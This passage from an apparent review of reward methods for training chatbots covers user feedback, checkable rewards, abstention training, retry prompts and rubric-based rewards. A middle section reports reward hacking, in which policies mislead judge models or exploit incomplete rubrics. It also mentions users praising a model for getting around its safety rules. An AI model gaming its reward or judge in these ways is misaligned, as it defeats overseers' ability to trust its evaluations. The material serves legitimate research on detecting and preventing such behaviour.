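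Feedback is hard to identify automatically. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback they had marked, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Praise can also reward the wrong behaviour, since some users praised a model for going along with an attempt to get around its safety rules.

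Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints help in training. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained, drawn from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini write a better reply to the original request, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two 7B models to imitate these replies.

| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
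|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. One explanation is that users often add a preference in the complaint that wasn't in their original request. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model trained on the corrected answer learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. This does more harm when users have already specified exactly what they want.

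Jin and colleagues also had a model rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained with DPO using the rewrite as the preferred reply. They kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original, and found this filtering essential, so user feedback supplemented a conventional reward model but didn't replace it. Their method also raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent, though in that experiment simulated users pointed out the errors.

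### Learning without a separate reward model

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message without first classifying it as praise or complaint. The policy goes over the recorded reply twice, once with the original history and once with the user's next message added as guidance. The credit for each token is the change in its log-probability:

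A = log P(token | history, next message) − log P(token | history)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.6 to 0.15, that word's credit is log(0.15/0.6), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely.

This only works if the model treats the future message as guidance. Complaints are more likely after bad replies than good ones, so a model that only inferred which reply had led to a complaint would give the bad reply a higher probability. The prompt therefore tells the model to use the future message to guide its answer.

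Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3 4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 and Qwen3 8B from 49.3 to 51.9. Two Olmo 3 models gained 0.9 and 1.4 points. Most other scores stayed the same or rose slightly, but Qwen3 4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of difficult prompts.

These results show that messages from real users can improve a model even when other models wrote the replies in the data. The method assigns credit to individual tokens, but it uses only the next message, so it can miss delayed effects. The tests measured the quality of replies, not whether users were more satisfied or better off.

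### Is the feedback noisy, or is the judge wrong?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that evaluation with judge models obscures the value of user feedback. They had two models revise faulty replies with and without feedback. Some faults were artificial, such as a swapped name or a missing step, and the others came from real conversations. One judge that could read the feedback checked whether each revision fixed the problem. A second comparison, made without the feedback, was used to pick the better revision. The last column covers only cases where feedback was needed to fix the problem.

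| Faults and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Artificial, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback clearly helped with the artificial faults, where the right correction was known. In the cases where only feedback had led to a fix, the judge often failed to prefer the corrected reply. Ties also count as failures, so a score of 34 per cent doesn't mean the judge chose the worse reply in all the other cases.

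The evidence from real conversations is weaker. When humans checked the decisions about whether a problem was fixed, agreement was κ = 0.81 for artificial faults but only 0.24 for real ones. The judge in the second comparison also had no access to what the user asked for later, so its preference for the other reply may have been reasonable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to keep only feedback that would apply to anyone with the same question, which left 47.9 per cent of the cases.

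Biased judges may explain some of the poor WildBench results, since a language model scored those too. But the 2026 experiment only revised individual replies and did not train a policy. To test this explanation, researchers could repeat the 2025 training and have people with the same requests compare the resulting models.

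## Can checkable rewards or written rubrics replace the preference model?

Checkable rewards can replace a preference model when a conversation ends in an answer that a program can test. Written rubrics extend the idea to other conversations, but policies learn to exploit them too. Almost all the evidence comes from single replies or from one task spread over about five turns.

Developers have moved much of their training to checkable rewards because these allow longer training before quality falls. Unlike a preference model, a program that compares an answer with the known solution is as accurate after 10,000 training steps as after ten. Checkable rewards can still be wrong, since faulty code sometimes passes its unit tests. In dialogue, they also require an outcome that a program can test, such as the final state of a shop's database.

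### Rewarding a model for waiting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, applied checkable rewards to the split instructions on which models get lost. Their method, RLAAR, gives the policy a maths or programming problem in up to five pieces, one per turn. In some conversations the last pieces never arrive, so the problem has no solution. The reward depends only on the final reply:

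- If the policy has received every piece, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
- If pieces are missing, a reply containing the word "Abstain" earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

The policy has to work out from the conversation whether it has enough information to answer. The share of unsolvable conversations, m, must stay small, or the policy can earn more by always abstaining than by always answering. Always abstaining earns m on average, while always answering earns (1 − m) times the policy's accuracy. With an accuracy of 60 per cent and m at 0.1, always answering earns 0.54 and always abstaining earns 0.1. With m at 0.5, they earn 0.3 and 0.5. Something close to this happened to a 1.7B model at m = 0.5, which abstained in 93 per cent of unsolvable conversations but kept only 27 per cent of its single-message score on solvable ones. The main experiments used m = 0.1.

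Early in training, a correct answer after five turns is so rare that most conversations would earn nothing. The curriculum therefore starts with easier ones:

1. The policy trains on complete problems, and the program records its average reward.
2. Problems then arrive in two pieces. Whenever the average reward reaches 80 per cent of the recorded level, the number of pieces goes up by one, to a maximum of five.
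3. In the last stage, the number of pieces varies at random from one to five.

The table shows Qwen3 8B's results on four tasks from the original benchmark. "Share kept" is the score with split instructions divided by the score when all the pieces come in one message.

| Task | Split, before | Split, after | Share kept, before | Share kept, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 72.8 | 82.2 | 82% | 94% |
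| Python functions | 35.0 | 44.8 | 58% | 71% |
| Database queries | 46.1 | 63.2 | 61% | 81% |
| Calls to software tools | 48.5 | 52.3 | 49% | 54% |
| Average | 50.6 | 60.6 | 63% | 75% |

Training recovered about a third of the performance lost in multi-turn conversations. The model improved even on database queries, although the training data contained only maths and programming. It also recognised 73 per cent of unsolvable conversations, up from 34 per cent.

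The simulated user was just as passive after training as before, so the improvement must come from the model. This supports the disputed view that the model's unreliable behaviour causes part of the loss, although two thirds of the loss remained after training.

The abstention reward contributed more than the practice with split problems. The share that the 1.7B model kept rose from 59 to 64 per cent with the accuracy reward alone, and to 72 per cent with both rewards. Without the curriculum, it reached 63 per cent. Training the 8B model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't raise its share.

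RLAAR teaches a model to wait for missing details, but users also need it to ask for them. The training doesn't encourage this, because a question about the missing detail gets no reward unless the reply also contains the word "Abstain", and the next piece of information arrives whatever the policy writes.

### What a retry message teaches

RLAAR's user never objects to a wrong answer. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with checkable rewards on single replies, then had a user tell it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70 per cent of the cases where it failed five times, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

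Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy's probability on a few answers. If a policy gives the same wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and ignores the retry message, it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of giving that answer on five attempts in a row. To avoid this, the policy has to use the record of its failed attempts.

The remedy, called UFO, needs no new data. During training, the program adds a message such as "Try Again" after every wrong answer and stops at the first correct one or after a fixed number of attempts. The full reward for a conversation solved at attempt t is

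R = γ^t − λ(1 − E/t)

Here γ is 0.5, E is the number of different answers and λ is the strength of the penalty for repetition. Solving the problem on the first attempt earns a reward of 0.5. If we set λ to 0.1 for illustration, solving it on the third attempt earns 0.125 after two different mistakes but 0.09 after the same mistake twice. Lowering the reward with each attempt reduced the number of attempts by about 10 per cent without lowering the success rate.

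The table shows how often models found the right answer to a maths problem within five attempts.

| Model | Untrained | Single-turn training | With retry messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.9 | 74.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.8 | 86.7 | 92.2 |

The peak success rate was over 8 per cent higher with the message than with a blank in its place, but the exact wording hardly mattered.

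The 3B Qwen model's score on the knowledge test MMLU also rose, from 66.8 to 85.2, but this is weaker evidence of better reasoning. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will always find the right one within five attempts, whereas avoiding repetition isn't enough to solve the maths problems.

UFO depends on a user who knows when an answer is wrong. A tutor or a programmer who runs the code can tell, but someone asking for medical advice usually can't. Each conversation is also just one question and repeated attempts at it, so it doesn't test whether a model can follow a change of subject or remember a preference.

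### Turning criteria into a score

A rubric replaces the answer check with a list of criteria, and a judge model decides whether a reply meets each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if reply y to prompt x meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which describe mistakes to avoid, get 0.9. An answer check is the special case of a single criterion.

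Suppose a user is talking to an assistant about stress at work. At turn two, they mention that breathing exercises make them panic. At turn six, they ask how to get through the night. Reply A recommends a breathing exercise and gives a helpline number. Reply B suggests writing down tomorrow's tasks and calling a friend.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests something the user can do tonight | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
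| Acknowledges how the user feels | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids anything the user has said makes things worse | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions a source of further help | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

A scores 2.0/2.9, or 0.69, and B scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. Only the third criterion depends on an earlier turn. A judge that reads only the last exchange would miss the problem with the breathing exercise, give A a perfect score, and rank it above B. Scoring dialogue with a rubric therefore requires criteria that refer to earlier turns and a judge that uses those turns.

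### Do rubrics make a better reward?

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, mostly with the help of a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best version gave the judge the rubric and asked for one overall rating, rather than adding up the weights of the criteria met. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher than one trained on overall ratings without a rubric. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7 per cent.

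A smaller experiment on HealthBench separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| Overall rating guided by a rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

Both helped, and rubrics written by people did about as well (34.8) as those a model wrote from a reference answer. But HealthBench also scores replies with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged replies in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The experiments also compared rubrics with a judge's ratings, not with a preference model trained on human choices, so they can't show whether rubrics are better than such a model. Gunjal and colleagues note that their method still needs validation in dialogue.

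### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score by misleading the judge or by exploiting what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts.

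Every 25 steps, the three checkers reviewed the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected, by weight, rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. Typical errors included accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that covered the right topic without making the required point.

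A more accurate judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three checkers preferred its replies to the untrained model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

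The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something made up 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6 per cent. It is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could go wrong. This may also explain why removing the pitfall criteria made no difference in one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics couldn't anticipate the most important mistakes.

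The evidence against the trained policy comes from language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. But the pattern also appeared with HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this decline during training. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same policy on separate test questions. Claude's score for an 8B model on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 per cent. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak, and by then the model's replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

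Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step. All replies to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. Suppose one reply leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second. Replies that are better in several ways therefore get a steadier reward. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

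The table gives Claude's average scores for steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The 8B science policy reached 67.5 with the full rubric before falling, so stopping at that point would have been better than continuing with dropout. Knowing when to stop requires a stronger judge or another warning sign. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same habit. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together.

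Other researchers are trying to detect or prevent reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

### When experts share a rubric but disagree

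People also need to agree on what a rubric should reward. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues barely agreed, despite detailed descriptions for every score and a 90-minute joint practice session. They agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledges an AI system's limits.

One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Of the replies that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 96 per cent a 2.

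A more precise criterion, such as "states that it comes from an AI", would probably make the raters' verdicts agree, but someone would still have to decide whether it belongs in the rubric. If a rater is harsher than the others by a constant amount, GRPO removes the difference when it subtracts the group's average score. But a rater who gives almost every reply the same score provides hardly any ranking to learn from.

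Experts agree better on some narrowly defined qualities. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters followed models' behaviour over many days. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for a scale of stages in recognising the problem, but 0.51 to 0.62 for three other outcomes. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement (κ) between two experts was 0.80 on whether replies soothed the user and 0.40 on whether they endorsed the user's view. Experts can agree much less when they judge whole transcripts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling transcript, and the reliability of a single rater was at most 0.26.

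### Combining rubrics and preference models

The main advantage of a rubric is that people can read it. If a policy starts adding pointless disclaimers, a developer can find the criterion that rewards them and change it in minutes. Correcting a preference model requires new comparisons and another round of training, which may not remove the problem.

A preference model can learn from choices that people can't fully explain. A psychologist may recognise that a reply is too eager or badly timed without being able to state a rule. Baldo and colleagues defend preference models for this reason. But without explicit rules, a model can also learn to reward habits nobody intended, such as opening with "Okay".

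Dynalize combines a preference model with written penalties. This combination is well suited to the weakness Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the written part lists only things to avoid, and the policy's own replies show which ones to include. In multi-turn training, however, each penalty counts only once per conversation. A conversation with four replies that open with "Okay" loses no more reward than a conversation with one, so the penalty doesn't specifically target repetition.

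Rubrics can also supplement checkable rewards. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one experiment found that using answer checks for problems with a known solution and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either reward alone. In a long conversation, a program could check whether the assistant booked the right flight, and a rubric could cover how it treated the user.

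These methods have had little testing in free conversation:

| Method | Reward | Training conversations |
|---|---|---|
| RLAAR | answer check and abstention | one problem in up to five turns |
| UFO | answer check | up to ten attempts at one question |
| Rubrics as Rewards | rubric | one reply |
| Rubric Dropout | part of a rubric | one reply |
| Dynalize | preference model and written penalties | one reply, or up to four in a second experiment |

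Only Dynalize used free conversation during training, and only for four replies. It was tested on MindEval, where a judge follows written guidelines from Pombal and colleagues and gives low marks for advice that doesn't fit the patient's situation or for validation without therapeutic direction. These guidelines are a rubric for whole conversations, but Baldo and colleagues used them only for evaluation. MICA comes closest to rubric training in long conversations. Its conversations last up to 30 turns, and a judge scores the simulated user's emotional needs after every reply.
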